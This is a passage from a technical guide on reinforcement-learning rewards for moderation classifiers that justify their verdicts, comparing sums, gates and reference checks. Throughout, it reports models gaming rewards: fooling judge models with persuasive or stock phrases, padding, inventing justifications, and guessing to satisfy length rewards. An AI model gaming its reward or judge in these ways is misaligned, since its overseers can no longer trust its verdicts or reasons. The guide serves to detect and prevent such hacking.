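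The reasons improved a lot on cases like those in training. Rationale consistency rose from 0.2505 to 0.3718, whereas it had fallen with the verdict-only reward. One-sided praise dropped from 17.76% of the reasons before training to 0.05%, and 98.7% of reasons now cited concrete evidence. Part of this improvement follows from how Wang and colleagues prepared the experts' comments. They told GPT-5 to keep only points about problems and errors, so a reason that merely praised the winner was unlikely to match any of them.

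On creative writing, which was not in the training data, rationale consistency rose only from 0.2385 to 0.2526. The verdict-only model got worse on the same test, so outside the training domain the reward for reasons mostly prevented a decline. That still seems useful. When Wang and colleagues used each of the two 30B judges to train another model, the version trained with the reasons-based judge scored 69.1% on a creative-writing benchmark and the other version scored 62.0%. On difficult general prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

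None of these results shows whether the model invents fewer reasons. The judge's prompt contains only the two lists of reasons, without the responses they describe, so the judge can't distinguish an invented reason from a true one that the experts left out.

### Against a reference justification

Few teams have experts' comments on every training case. In R-Align, Lai and colleagues had Gemini-3-Pro write a reference justification for each case instead. During training, a judge model accepts or rejects each new justification using the same test they use to measure spurious correctness. The reward is 1 if the verdict is right and the judge accepts the justification, and 0 otherwise. This judge also receives the two responses, so it could detect invented claims about them.

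The next table shows how the two rewards would treat the six kitten answers under GRPO. It assumes the list-matching judge credits B with only its last reason, the sale of live animals, and credits D with the kittens and the price.

| Answer | Verdict only | Experts' points | Reference justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, sound | +0.71 | +1.79 | +2.24 |
| B, invented quotation | +0.71 | −0.53 | −0.45 |
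| C, no reasons | +0.71 | −0.74 | −0.45 |
| D, contradicts itself | +0.71 | +0.95 | −0.45 |
| E, consistent but wrong | −1.41 | −0.74 | −0.45 |
| F, no reasons and wrong | −1.41 | −0.74 | −0.45 |

Both rewards make B and C less likely, even though their verdicts are right. No reward for consistency made B less likely. D does well under the reward for matching the experts' points because it reports two of the three facts correctly, and the matching doesn't check what D concludes from them.

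Lai and colleagues used PPO here too. These are their results in percent, with spurious correctness again meaning right verdicts with a rejected justification.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, verdict only | Accuracy, R-Align | Spurious correctness, verdict only | Spurious correctness, R-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, HelpSteer3 | 72.9 | 73.1 | 44.6 | 34.6 |
| 8B, RewardBench2 | 89.2 | 89.8 | 25.9 | 21.7 |
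| 8B, PPE-Preference | 63.7 | 63.6 | 47.4 | 34.9 |
| 14B, HelpSteer3 | 75.5 | 76.3 | 46.9 | 29.2 |
| 14B, RewardBench2 | 88.1 | 92.0 | 29.0 | 14.6 |
| 14B, PPE-Preference | 65.7 | 65.7 | 45.7 | 26.9 |

Spurious correctness fell in all six comparisons, and in the 14B model it ended 5 to 11 points below its level before any training. Accuracy hardly changed, except for the 14B model on RewardBench2. The justifications are still far from reliable, as the judge rejects those behind more than a quarter of the 14B model's correct verdicts on two of the benchmarks.

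It is harder to tell how much of the improvement is better reasoning and how much is a closer match to Gemini's way of reasoning. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the references for both training and testing, and it also judged the results. For most of the training data and two of the benchmarks, it was given the right label and instructed to support it. If the responses did not differ materially, it was instructed to explain how tone, brevity or formatting justified the label. A model trained on such references may learn to give superficial reasons for close cases, and the judge would accept them.

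Two results suggest that the improvement is at least partly real. For HelpSteer3, Gemini based its references on the comments of human reviewers, and spurious correctness fell there by as much as elsewhere. Lai and colleagues also used each judge to train a further model, Qwen3-8B, and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks:

| Judge that supplied the reward | 8B judge | 14B judge |
|---|---|---|
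| Not trained further | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Trained on verdicts only | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| Trained with R-Align | 59.7 | 61.7 |

Without this training, Qwen3-8B scored 53.9. Training with the R-Align judges led to scores about two points higher than training with the verdict-only judges, mostly because of two benchmarks that test general conversation. But with the 8B judges, the score for following precise instructions was lower with R-Align (26.9) than without it (30.3).

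Across the judges that Lai and colleagues compared, the fidelity score, which counts correct verdicts with accepted justifications, correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the later model's average, while accuracy correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38. These figures come from a handful of judges, several of them versions of the same model, but they fit the earlier observation that accuracy alone is a poor guide to how good a judge is for training. Neither study tests the equivalent for a moderation classifier, which would be whether sound justifications predict accuracy on new kinds of listing.

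### Against labelled facts about the input

A program can check a justification without a judge model if someone has labelled the facts that matter. The best example comes from a classification task. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Facial-R1*, trained a model to name the emotion in a photograph of a face and to explain it through visible muscle movements, such as a lowered brow or raised cheeks. Psychologists have a standard catalogue of these movements, and several datasets list the ones in each picture. After fine-tuning on 300 explanations from GPT-4o-mini, the model trained with GRPO and this reward:

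reward = F1 of the movements named + 1 for the right emotion + 1 for the right format

An invented movement lowers precision and an overlooked one lowers recall, so both reduce the reward.

Wu and colleagues then removed one part of the reward at a time in shorter runs of 600 steps:

| Reward | Movements, F1 | Emotion, accuracy | Explanation, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 60.4 | 85.7 | 6.01 |
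| Without movements | 43.1 | 76.9 | 5.35 |
| Without emotion | 58.9 | 68.9 | 5.64 |
| Without format | 60.0 | 71.6 | 5.86 |

The reward for movements improved movement recognition by 17 points, as expected, and emotion recognition by almost nine points. The second gain suggests that grounding can make the verdict more accurate. Leaving out the format reward lowered accuracy by 14 points, probably because the evaluation counted answers it couldn't parse as wrong. This could affect the other rows too, so some caution is necessary.

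Wu and colleagues present the method as a remedy for hallucinated reasoning, but they don't report how often the explanations contain invented details. F1 covers only the catalogued movements, so if an explanation gets them all right, adding an invented detail such as "tears in her eyes" would not lower its F1. GPT-4o-mini scores the explanations by comparing them with a reference explanation, so this score measures similarity more than truth.

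Zhao, Shen and Pan, in *Trustworthiness-as-Reward* (December 2025), use the same idea for text. Their 7B model must answer 15 yes-or-no questions about a medical abstract before listing which of 15 categories it belongs to. "Trustworthiness" is the share of these questions the model answers correctly. All the models in this table were first fine-tuned on about 11,000 abstracts.

| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 | Questions answered correctly |
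|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.746 | 0.867 | 0.802 | 80.2% |
| SFT, then reward for F1 | 0.774 | 0.874 | 0.821 | 84.3% |
| SFT, then reward for F1 and questions | 0.825 | 0.845 | 0.835 | 86.3% |

The reward for the questions raised F1 by 0.014, with higher precision and lower recall. The abstract gives a gain of about 0.15 over fine-tuning without reasoning, but the model fine-tuned that way scored 0.820 in the results, so the gain is 0.015. The scores for the fine-tuned model with questions also differ by 0.016 between two tables (0.786 and 0.802), which is more than the gain from the new reward.

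A larger problem is that the questions follow the definitions of the 15 categories, so a right answer to "Does this abstract concern diseases?" is nearly the same as the right label for the category "diseases". The reward then checks the verdict twice and does little to measure whether the justification matches the evidence. Questions about facts that don't map directly onto the verdict would test grounding better.

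A marketplace could do this with fairly little effort. For the ban on live animals, it would ask whether the animals are alive, whether there is a price, and whether the seller is a registered shelter. It can check the seller's status in the account data, and can often look up the price too. Kitten answers D and E would still be right on all three questions, because their mistake is in applying the rule to the facts. The marketplace would therefore need a separate question about the rule, such as whether the exception covers private sellers.

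### Against an encyclopedia

If nobody has labelled the facts, a team can turn the claim-by-claim check suggested earlier for audits into a reward. Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, did this for factual questions such as the name of the horse in *Dances with Wolves*. This is question answering and not classification, but the same procedure would work with a listing and a policy in place of the encyclopedia. GPT-4o-mini splits the reasoning into claims, and a small model checks whether matching Wikipedia articles support them. The reward, leaving aside a point for the format, is

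right answer: 2

wrong answer: −1 + min(supported claims / 15, 1)

A wrong answer with three supported claims gets −0.8, and one with twelve gets −0.2. A right answer gets 2 regardless of its reasoning. This reward doesn't discourage invented justifications for right verdicts, since B would earn as much as A. The formula also counts supported claims without deducting anything for unsupported ones.

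Ren and colleagues compared training with and without the reward for facts. The scores are for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained with rewards for format and correct answers in every row. "Warm-up" means fine-tuning on 1,798 examples first.

| Training | TruthfulQA | SimpleQA | Chinese SimpleQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warm-up, no fact reward | 34.8 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 37.9 |
| No warm-up, fact reward | 33.5 | 1.3 | 11.0 | 34.3 |
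| Warm-up, no fact reward | 37.8 | 4.0 | 13.8 | 33.3 |
| Warm-up, fact reward | 38.2 | 4.6 | 13.9 | 37.4 |

After the warm-up, the fact reward raised the three factuality scores by half a point or less. Without the warm-up, it mostly lowered the scores. Ren and colleagues attribute the losses to conflicting goals and reward hacking. On AIME 2025, a mathematics test, the score without warm-up fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, a difference of only four problems out of 30.

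These tests grade only the final answers, so they can't show whether the claims in the reasoning became more accurate, which would be more relevant to an auditor. A 7B model also has to recall facts about films and capitals from memory, and a reward can't teach it many new ones. A moderation model has the listing and the policy in its prompt, so it can learn to copy facts instead of inventing them. KnowRL's weak results therefore don't imply that checking claims against the listing would achieve as little.

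### Padded, vague and persuasive justifications

A model can score well on each of these rewards without reasoning well, most simply by writing more. This table applies four scoring rules to invented justifications of the kitten verdict. In the last column, the three decisive facts are the labelled ones, and any other claim counts as an error.

| Justification | Supported claims / 15 | Share of claims supported | Average precision | F1 with labelled facts |
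|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three decisive facts | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same, then one invention | 0.20 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| The same, then nine true but irrelevant details | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| One decisive fact only | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Rewarding the number of supported claims quadruples the score of a justification that adds nine trivial details. Rewarding the share of supported claims gives the full score to a single safe statement, so it would encourage length collapse. Average precision ignores whatever follows the last match, so a model can add guesses at the end without lowering its score, and sometimes one of them matches. The fixed number of reasons in Wang and colleagues' evaluation prevents this, but they dropped the limit during training. It would be safer to keep the limit and penalize each reason that the listing doesn't support.

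One-to-one matching prevents a vague reason from earning credit for several points. In both R-Align and the method of Wang and colleagues, the judge is also instructed not to count vague remarks, such as that one response is "more detailed". A judge may not always follow this instruction over thousands of judgments, so a team should test it with vague justifications of its own.

A model can also write its justification to persuade the judge. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested seven persuasion techniques on models that grade solutions, and persuasive wording often raised the scores of flawed solutions with every judge tested. The study didn't train a model against the judges, so it doesn't show whether a model would learn to exploit this weakness during training.

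Others have emerged during training. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a run in which Qwen2.5-72B compared each answer with a reference solution and rewarded those that agreed. The model being trained ended up writing only phrases like "Thought process:" or "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and the judge kept accepting them. Giving the judge a reference answer therefore does not by itself prevent this. The model that got worse with RRM-32B as its judge did so more slowly, and its reward rose steadily throughout.

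*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a study of mathematics problems, offers a way to measure such failures. The judge supplies the only reward, and every ten steps the model answers 100 test problems twice. The exploitation rate is the share of these 200 answers that use a given trick and are wrong, but that the judge still accepts. Exploitation counts as having begun when this rate is at least five percentage points above its starting value in two consecutive tests. Because only the rise matters, errors that the judge made from the start don't count as hacking.

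As a check, the study included a judge that deliberately accepted every answer that lacked the usual box around the result. One model began to exploit this loophole at step 150, after the judge had accepted about 300 unboxed answers. At 256 samples per step, the model had written about 38,400 answers by then, so less than 1% used the trick, and someone reading 50 at random would probably have missed it. In another run against the same kind of judge, a model that had not been seeded with the trick produced only five such answers in 76,800 samples and never exploited the loophole.

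This suggests testing the judge on what the starting model already writes. A team can sample a few thousand justifications, collect the bad ones that the judge accepts, and see what they have in common. Tricks that turn up regularly are the most urgent to fix, although rare ones can still become common in a long run. Before training, the team should also give the judge some planted justifications:

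- an empty justification, and one that consists only of "I have compared the listing with the rule"
- the three decisive facts plus an invented quotation
- ten plausible reasons, of which two are right
- a weak argument with a sentence saying that any careful reviewer would agree

A judge that gets only the short reasons has less text that could sway it, but it needs the listing to detect invented reasons. It doesn't need the verdict, the format tags or any closing remarks. During training, a second judge from another company can score 200 fixed cases every few dozen steps. If the first judge's acceptance rate rises and the second's doesn't, a person should read the justifications on which they disagree. When Lai and colleagues trained models against their judges, they counted an answer as a loss if it was more than 40% to 60% longer than a reference answer, with the stricter limit for long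 references.

Scoring each reasoning step separately lets the judge check one small claim at a time. But Liu and colleagues warn in their survey of reward models that this can lead to severe reward hacking in reinforcement learning, because step scores are noisier than scores for whole answers.

### Annotation and judge calls

Wang and colleagues argue that their method adds little work for annotators, who should be writing down their reasons anyway. That applies to teams that already collect comments, but the paper's creative-writing test set gives an idea of the work involved in starting from nothing. Three annotators examined each of 350 cases, and 207 were left after removing those on which they disagreed, or about five annotations per usable case. Moderators often disagree too, and discarding those cases would remove many of the borderline listings that a classifier most needs to learn.

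References from a stronger model cost one call per training case, but as Lai and colleagues acknowledge, their quality depends on the model that writes them. The judge's own calls add up faster. Suppose the marketplace trains on 2,000 listings with eight rollouts each and goes through the data twice, which produces 32,000 justifications:

| What the reward checks against | Human work | Model calls during training |
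|---|---|---|
| Experts' points | Comments on 2,000 listings | 32,000 to match the lists |
| A reference justification | Spot checks of 2,000 references | 32,000 to compare justifications |
| The listing, claim by claim | None, apart from checking the judge | 32,000 to split the text, 160,000 to check five claims each |
| Three labelled facts | Up to 6,000 labels, fewer if account data supply some | None, if the model reports the facts in a fixed format |

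If a wrong verdict gets no reward regardless of its justification, the trainer can skip the judge for it, which saves a fifth of the calls when the model is 80% accurate. Using a smaller judge saves more. Lai and colleagues considered Gemini-3-Pro too expensive for training and used GPT-OSS-120B, the open model that agreed with it most. Qwen3-14B, about an eighth of the size, scored only one to four points lower in F1. Wang and colleagues used a fast 30B model to match the lists. KnowRL also uses a small model to check single claims, but Ren and colleagues still describe the retrieval and the frequent calls to an outside service as a bottleneck.

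For a rule with a few clear conditions, labelled facts are the best place to start, because they avoid using a judge model that could be fooled and can also be used for evaluation. Long policies with many exceptions need points or references written by experts, and the judge should receive these with the listing and the policy text.

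## Combining the rewards by sums, gates and weights

GRPO needs a single number for each rollout, so a team that scores verdicts, format and justifications separately has to combine the scores. Adding the scores can teach a model quite different behavior from multiplying them, even if every score is accurate.

### Meta's four-part sum

After the justifications of their moderation models had shrunk to almost nothing, Liu and colleagues at Meta replaced the verdict-only reward with a sum:

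R = ¼ · verdict + ¼ · format + ¼ · length + ¼ · rubric

- The verdict part checks the final label and needs no judge.
- The format part checks that the reasoning and the answer are in the right places, so that a program can read them.
- The length part rewards justifications within a target range, to leave room for reasoning and prevent bare labels.
- The rubric part scores the whole justification on whether it follows the instructions, fits the policy and applies the criteria correctly. In a profile-matching task, one question was whether the reasoning compares the two profile images correctly. The answers come from a judge model or from human annotations.

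On Task1 they added the parts in stages. The table gives F1 with its confidence interval:

| Reward | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and format | 0.49 (0.41 to 0.58) | 0.47 (0.40 to 0.55) |
| Length added | 0.49 (0.38 to 0.60) | 0.54 (0.44 to 0.63) |
| Rubric added | 0.61 (0.51 to 0.71) | 0.60 (0.50 to 0.70) |

The full four-part reward did best in both models. All the intervals within each model overlap, but that doesn't rule out a real difference. If these are 95% intervals with independent errors, the full reward beats the simplest one by about 1.8 standard errors in Qwen3 8B and 2.0 in the other model. The gain from length to rubric is only 1.6 and 0.9 standard errors. So the full reward probably helps, but the table doesn't separate out how much of the gain comes from the rubric. A case-by-case comparison on the same test set would be more informative.

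The length reward did not improve F1 in one model. In the other, it raised recall from 0.49 to 0.67 at about the same precision. Adding the rubric reward mainly raised precision, from 0.41 to 0.54 and from 0.45 to 0.54 in the two models. On Task3, where people had supplied the rubric labels, the rubric reward raised the area under the precision-recall curve by four points over the verdict and format rewards alone.

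Liu and colleagues also saw the verdict score level off early while the rubric score kept rising for most of training. The ablation has no version with the rubric but without the length part. It also measures only verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the justifications contained less invented material.

### An equal sum on the kitten listing

Suppose each part is 0 or 1, and the judge passes A and E on the rubric because both go through the facts, the rule and the exception in order. C and F are too short for the length range.

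| Answer | Verdict | Format | Length | Rubric | Sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, sound | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | +1.41 |
| B, invented quotation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | +0.35 |
| C, no reasons | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.71 |
| D, contradicts itself | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | +0.35 |
| E, careful but wrong | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | +0.35 |
| F, no reasons and wrong | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | −1.77 |

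Unlike a verdict-only reward, the sum separates A from B and discourages C. But it encourages E as much as B, because each fails only one of the four parts, even though E reaches the wrong verdict and B reaches the right one with a made-up quotation. A stricter judge would also fail E for stretching the exception. E would then get −0.52, the same as C, while B would rise to +0.52.

C has the right verdict but a negative advantage. *GDEPO* (2026) shows that this can happen whenever other rewards are added to correctness. It is desirable here because C gives no reasons, but a misplaced tag can also give a correct response a negative advantage.

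A sum can also pull training toward whichever reward is easiest to earn. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) analyse a model that can write two kinds of answer. The first kind always earns an easy reward, such as one for brevity, and is correct 10% of the time. The second is correct 91% of the time but earns the easy reward only 10% of the time. If correctness and the easy reward are worth one point each, the first kind averages 1.10 points and the second 1.01. They prove that training with a simplified version of GRPO then converges on the first kind from any starting point. The total reward rises while correctness falls from 91% to 10%.

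They also tested this on mathematics problems, with a second reward for answers under 200 tokens. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Reward | At least one of four answers right | Average tokens | Answers both right and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.6% | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 11.8% |
| Equal sum | 22.0% | 9 | 20.7% |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 brevity | 21.3% | 9 | 20.0% |
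| Only if both right and short | 21.9% | 9 | 20.5% |
| Correctness, with extra for brevity if right | 58.1% | 175 | 33.2% |

With the equal sum, the model stopped working through the problems and just printed a guess. On a yes-or-no moderation task, guesses would be right about half the time or more, so the same failure would reduce accuracy less and be easier to miss.

### What weights can and can't fix

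Raising the verdict's weight to 70%, with 10% for each of the other parts, lowers E to −1.08 on the kitten listing. It also raises B from +0.35 to +0.69, almost as high as under a verdict-only reward.

No set of weights solves both problems in this group. Let v, q and l be the weights of the verdict, the rubric and the length part. B falls below the group average only if q > v + l, and E only if v > q + l/2. These conditions can't both be true, so a team that uses a sum has to choose between encouraging some invented justifications and encouraging some wrong verdicts.

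As with the entropy reward, weights lose their effect when a group contains only two different rewards. In a group with one answer like E and three like F, training encourages E no matter how small the weights on length and the rubric are. Li and colleagues say this is why small weights don't protect correctness on hard problems. In another of their tests, the second reward was for negative answers, which were correct for only about 5% of problems. A weight of 0.1 was harmless in the 4B model, but in the 1.7B model every weight from 0.1 to 0.5 eventually led to almost 100% negative answers. Smaller weights only delayed this.

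The same effect can be useful when the classifier is accurate, because even a low-weight justification score can guide training once all the verdicts in a group are right.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that standardizing the sum of several rewards can erase differences between groups. With two rollouts and two rewards, a group with totals of 0 and 1 gets the same advantages (−0.71 and +0.71) as a group with totals of 0 and 2, although the better answer in the second group satisfied both rewards. The paper's method standardizes each reward separately, adds the results, and then standardizes again over the whole batch. Before that last step, the second group gets −1.41 and +1.41. In a task where models call outside tools, the method raised a 1.5B model's average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and its rate of correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%, averaged over five runs.

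Standardizing each reward separately makes the signal finer but doesn't give the verdict priority. On the kitten listing, it doubles every advantage from the equal sum and leaves their proportions unchanged, because verdict, length and rubric each split the six answers four to two or two to four. The final step then rescales the advantages across the batch. A single misplaced tag can still produce a very large advantage, but a low weight for the format now reduces it, because this method applies the weights after standardizing.

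The same NVIDIA team varied the weight of the reward for keeping answers to mathematics problems within a length limit. Reducing the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed little, and only 0.25 clearly weakened the limit's effect on the hardest problems. Giving the length reward only when the answer was right worked better. When each reward was standardized separately, this change raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

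Weights are easier to set for parts of similar difficulty. *Follow the Clues, Frame the Truth* (2026), a paper on emotion recognition, chose its weights by a coarse search on validation data: 4 for accuracy, 2 each for evidence and grounding, 1 for citing hypotheses, and 0.5 each for format and for comparing alternatives. Because accuracy makes up only 40% of the total, a wrong answer with full marks on everything else gets 6 points out of 10, more than the 4.5 for a right answer with only valid formatting.

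### Gates

A gate multiplies the scores instead of adding them:

R = verdict × justification score

Only A passes both on the kitten listing, so it gets +2.24 and the other five get −0.45 each. An answer with a wrong verdict fails however careful its prose is, and so does one with a right verdict and an invented quotation. Wang and colleagues used this form of reward for their judges, and R-Align's works the same way.

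Shu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *SAIL-RL*, compared multiplying reward scores with averaging them. Their model answers questions about images after deciding whether it needs to reason. The reward multiplies scores for that decision, the reasoning and the answer, then adds a small format reward. The product beat the average on all three benchmarks they report, by 3.3, 3.1 and 2.3 points, but they don't give confidence intervals.

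How much a gate helps depends on how easy it is to cheat. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines a program that checks the answer with a model that distinguishes the trained model's output from human examples. For bug fixing, adding and multiplying the two scores worked about equally well. In a programming task with an easy trick that fooled the checking program, the sum still rewarded the trick, while the product fell to zero once the second model detected it. Few tasks are as easy to get right by luck as a yes-or-no verdict, which is a reason to use a gate in classification.

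A gate can still reward invented justifications if the score inside it averages grounding with other checks. The reasoning score in *SAIL-RL* is the average of three yes-or-no checks, for logic, grounding and agreement with the answer. B is logical and consistent, so it could still earn two-thirds of the reward even if it fails the grounding check. A team that wants to prevent inventions should make grounding a separate condition. Shu and colleagues also found that yes-or-no decisions from the judge worked 2.1 to 4.4 points better than scores on a continuous scale, probably because judges can't reliably tell 0.7 from 0.8. Shifting the weights among the three checks changed the results by half a point or less.

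The main weakness of a full gate is that often no answer in a group passes it. If A were missing from the kitten group, all the other answers would score 0 and the model would learn nothing from the listing, not even that it is a violation. If the model writes an answer like A 5% of the time, only 34% of groups of eight contain one.

When Li and colleagues rewarded only answers that were both right and short, their model learned the same nine-token guesses as with the sum. Before training, only 0.3% of its answers met both conditions, and guessing was apparently an easier way to raise that share than shortening real solutions. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, also rewarded only right answers within a length limit, but their 1.5B model cut its reasoning by about 80% with no loss of accuracy. They dropped the KL penalty and the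 division by the standard deviation too, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, a full gate is clearly safer if the starting model already passes it fairly often.

### Why the verdict has to stay in the reward

When Wang and colleagues rewarded their judge models only for good reasons, the models learned to give verdicts that contradicted their own reasoning. They mention this only in a short note without figures, but it is plausible because the verdict doesn't affect such a reward.

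Suppose the reward counts how many of the experts' three points on the kitten listing appear in the justification. A and E both name the live animals, the price and the private seller, so both earn full marks despite their opposite verdicts. The model would also earn full marks if it wrote A's reasons and ended with "no violation". Training therefore reinforces whichever verdict follows a good list of reasons, right or wrong. Adding a reward for consistency wouldn't fully fix this, because E is consistent and would earn that reward too.

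### Gates with partial credit

A milder gate rewards every right verdict and adds more if the justification is good too. Li and colleagues use

R = verdict × (1 + λ · justification) / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, a correct verdict gets a reward of 0.5, or 1 if the justification is also good. A wrong verdict gets 0. In the brevity experiment, this reward kept most of the accuracy and shortened the answers by 44% compared with training on correctness alone.

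The next table compares the options on the kitten listing.

| Answer | Equal sum | Verdict counts 70% | Full gate | Partial credit, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, sound | +1.41 | +0.98 | +2.24 | +1.70 |
| B, invented quotation | +0.35 | +0.69 | −0.45 | +0.24 |
| C, no reasons | −0.71 | +0.39 | −0.45 | +0.24 |
| D, contradicts itself | +0.35 | +0.69 | −0.45 | +0.24 |
| E, careful but wrong | +0.35 | −1.08 | −0.45 | −1.21 |
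| F, no reasons and wrong | −1.77 | −1.67 | −0.45 | −1.21 |

Partial credit ranks the answers sensibly, but with λ = 1 it still slightly encourages B, C and D. Their rewards fall below the group average once λ exceeds 2, when a right verdict alone earns less than a third of the full reward. *StructReward* (2026) exceeds this threshold. It gives 0.10 for format, 0.25 for a right answer, 0.75 for sound steps if the answer is also right, and a small bonus for consistency. With those weights, B, C and D would get −0.16.

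If the group contains no answer like A, partial credit works like a verdict-only reward. B, C and D get +0.82 and the wrong answers get −1.22, whatever λ is. The model still learns the right verdict, but it also learns to invent justifications. The choice between a full gate and partial credit therefore depends mostly on how many groups contain a sound answer, which a team can count before training.

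*SCOPE-RL* (2026) offers a graded alternative. It multiplies a score for useful reasoning by one factor for each type of bad step, such as an error or a repetition:

factor = 1 − λ · (share of steps of that type), with λ < 1

Because the factors never reach zero, one flaw can't remove the whole reward. For a classifier, the share could be the fraction of its claims that are unsupported. Three of B's four claims are unsupported, so with λ = 0.8 it would keep 40% of its reward. The score for useful reasoning is essential here because C makes no claims, so without that score it would lose nothing and do as well as A.

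### Adding the justification reward later

Some teams may prefer to train on verdicts first and add the justification score once accuracy has risen. By then more verdicts are right, so fewer judge calls go to wrong answers and more justifications pass a full gate. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) similarly increases the weight of a reward based on a graph of relevant facts gradually, along with a length penalty. There seems to be no published test of such a schedule on a reasoning classifier.

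The justifications can get worse while a team waits to switch. If the model has already learned to write like C, there may be no sound justifications left to reward. A team that tries this should switch as soon as the justifications start to get shorter or the share of sound ones starts to fall, even if accuracy is still rising.

Partial credit has much the same effect without a schedule, because the justification score has more influence as more groups contain only correct verdicts.

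### Length targets and padding

A model can meet a length target without reasoning. Suppose C continues: "I have considered all the relevant details and weighed them with care." If this filler brings C into the target range, its advantage under the equal sum rises from −0.71 to +0.19. The thinking-length reward in the meme study can be met with filler in the same way. A model can meet an upper limit by guessing with little reasoning, as the nine-token guesses show. Similarly, in Li and colleagues' programming tests, a reward for speed produced programs that stopped immediately.

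The length reward is safer inside the gate, where it counts only if the verdict is right and the judge accepts the justification. It may then be unnecessary, since a judge that rejects empty justifications already encourages longer ones. If a team keeps a minimum length, it should also track the number of supported claims per justification, because more words with the same number of claims suggest padding.

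### One part at a time

The following order keeps the effect of each part visible.

1. Write six or so answers like A to F for a few real cases, score them with the planned reward and calculate the advantages. This takes an afternoon and would have exposed the tie between B and E.
2. Train with verdict and format only. Give the format a small weight, and drop it if nearly all answers already comply.
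3. Score the starting model's rollouts with the justification judge. If most groups contain a right verdict with a sound justification, use a full gate. Otherwise use partial credit.
4. Add a length part only if the justifications still shrink.
5. After each addition, compare the new model with the previous one on the same cases, using the same data and number of steps. Repeat the run at least once, because differences of a few points can come from chance.
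6. At the end, remove each part in turn. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), on finding the best explanation for a set of observations, did this with two rewards for the reasoning. Qwen3-4B scored 52.1 with both, and 50.3 and 50.2 with only one. A part whose removal changes nothing can go, which saves judge calls and closes a possible loophole.

Before step 3, it can help to train briefly on each added reward alone. Li and colleagues train for 300 steps per reward, then put the most trust in the one that moves the model least from its starting point. In their tests this was always correctness. A marketplace already knows that it wants correct verdicts, but the short runs also show how the model learns to exploit each reward.

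The team should keep one check out of the reward throughout. The rate of unsupported claims is a good choice, counted by the second judge suggested earlier, with a person confirming about a hundred cases. The team also shouldn't use this rate to choose between dozens of checkpoints, because picking the best of many would gradually fit the model to that check as well.

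## Making the verdict depend on the reasoning, and the risk of rewarding visible reasoning

A justification can pass every check for grounding and consistency without having influenced the verdict. For example, a classifier that flags any listing containing the word "kittens" can write answer A. Reviewers who compare A with the listing and the rule will find nothing wrong, and the decision is defensible whatever caused it.

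A becomes a problem when people use it to predict other decisions. Reviewers will expect the classifier to pass a registered shelter's listing, but it won't. A seller who offers the kittens for free instead will get the same notice again, because the price didn't affect the classifier's decision. An auditor who reads a thousand such justifications learns how the policy could support the decisions, but not how the classifier will treat next month's listings.

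Whether a model gives its reasons after it has already decided depends partly on training. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) studied Qwen3-8B as it followed a group conversation and decided whether to speak or stay silent. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the decision from the model's activations. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.66 before the reasoning, hardly better than a prediction from the conversation's text alone (0.63). After the reasoning, it scored 0.98. In a version they had fine-tuned to answer directly, the probe scored 0.997 before the model wrote anything. The original model therefore seems to have decided mostly during the reasoning, while any explanation from the fine-tuned version would come too late to affect its decision.

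### Adding causal importance or sufficiency to the reward

Yu and colleagues turned their two measures of reasoning into rewards. Causal importance (CIR) measures how far the probability of the answer moves when the reasoning stops early. Sufficiency (SR) checks whether a second model, the verifier, reaches the same answer from the reasoning with and without the question. The reward is one of these:

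R = correct answer + α · SR

R = correct answer + β · CIR

They tried several weights and found that 1 gave the best trade-off in both cases.

Computing CIR at every token would take too long during training, so they cut each reasoning text at ten evenly spaced points and averaged the results. At each cut, the model only has to score its answer, without writing any new reasoning. SR takes two calls to GPT-4o-mini per rollout, so they sampled four rollouts per question instead of eight to save money. For the marketplace's 32,000 training justifications, CIR would require about 320,000 short scoring passes, and SR would require 64,000 calls to the verifier.

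On puzzles, each reward raised the measure it targeted and generally the other one too. The reasoning contained more concrete steps and calculations. Final accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary GRPO, and three further runs with a CIR weight of 0.8 confirmed this, although accuracy rose more slowly at first. Yu and colleagues did not repeat the SR runs because of the verifier's cost. On puzzles that the model could hardly solve, neither reward reliably improved accuracy, since neither provides any information about the right answer.

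A model could earn the SR reward by copying the question into its reasoning. But scores on the stricter version of SR, which removes such copying, also rose during training, so copying can't explain the whole improvement.

On the kitten listing, the SR reward has a different weakness. If the verifier finds no answer in C and F, and the trainer counts that as a failure, A, B and D each get an advantage of +0.89, C and E get −0.45, and F gets −1.79. D contradicts itself but gets the same advantage as A because SR ignores the printed verdict. If the trainer also requires the verifier's answers to match that verdict, D drops to −0.24, but A and B both rise to +1.21, even though B contains an invented quotation.

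### Why two verdicts are a problem

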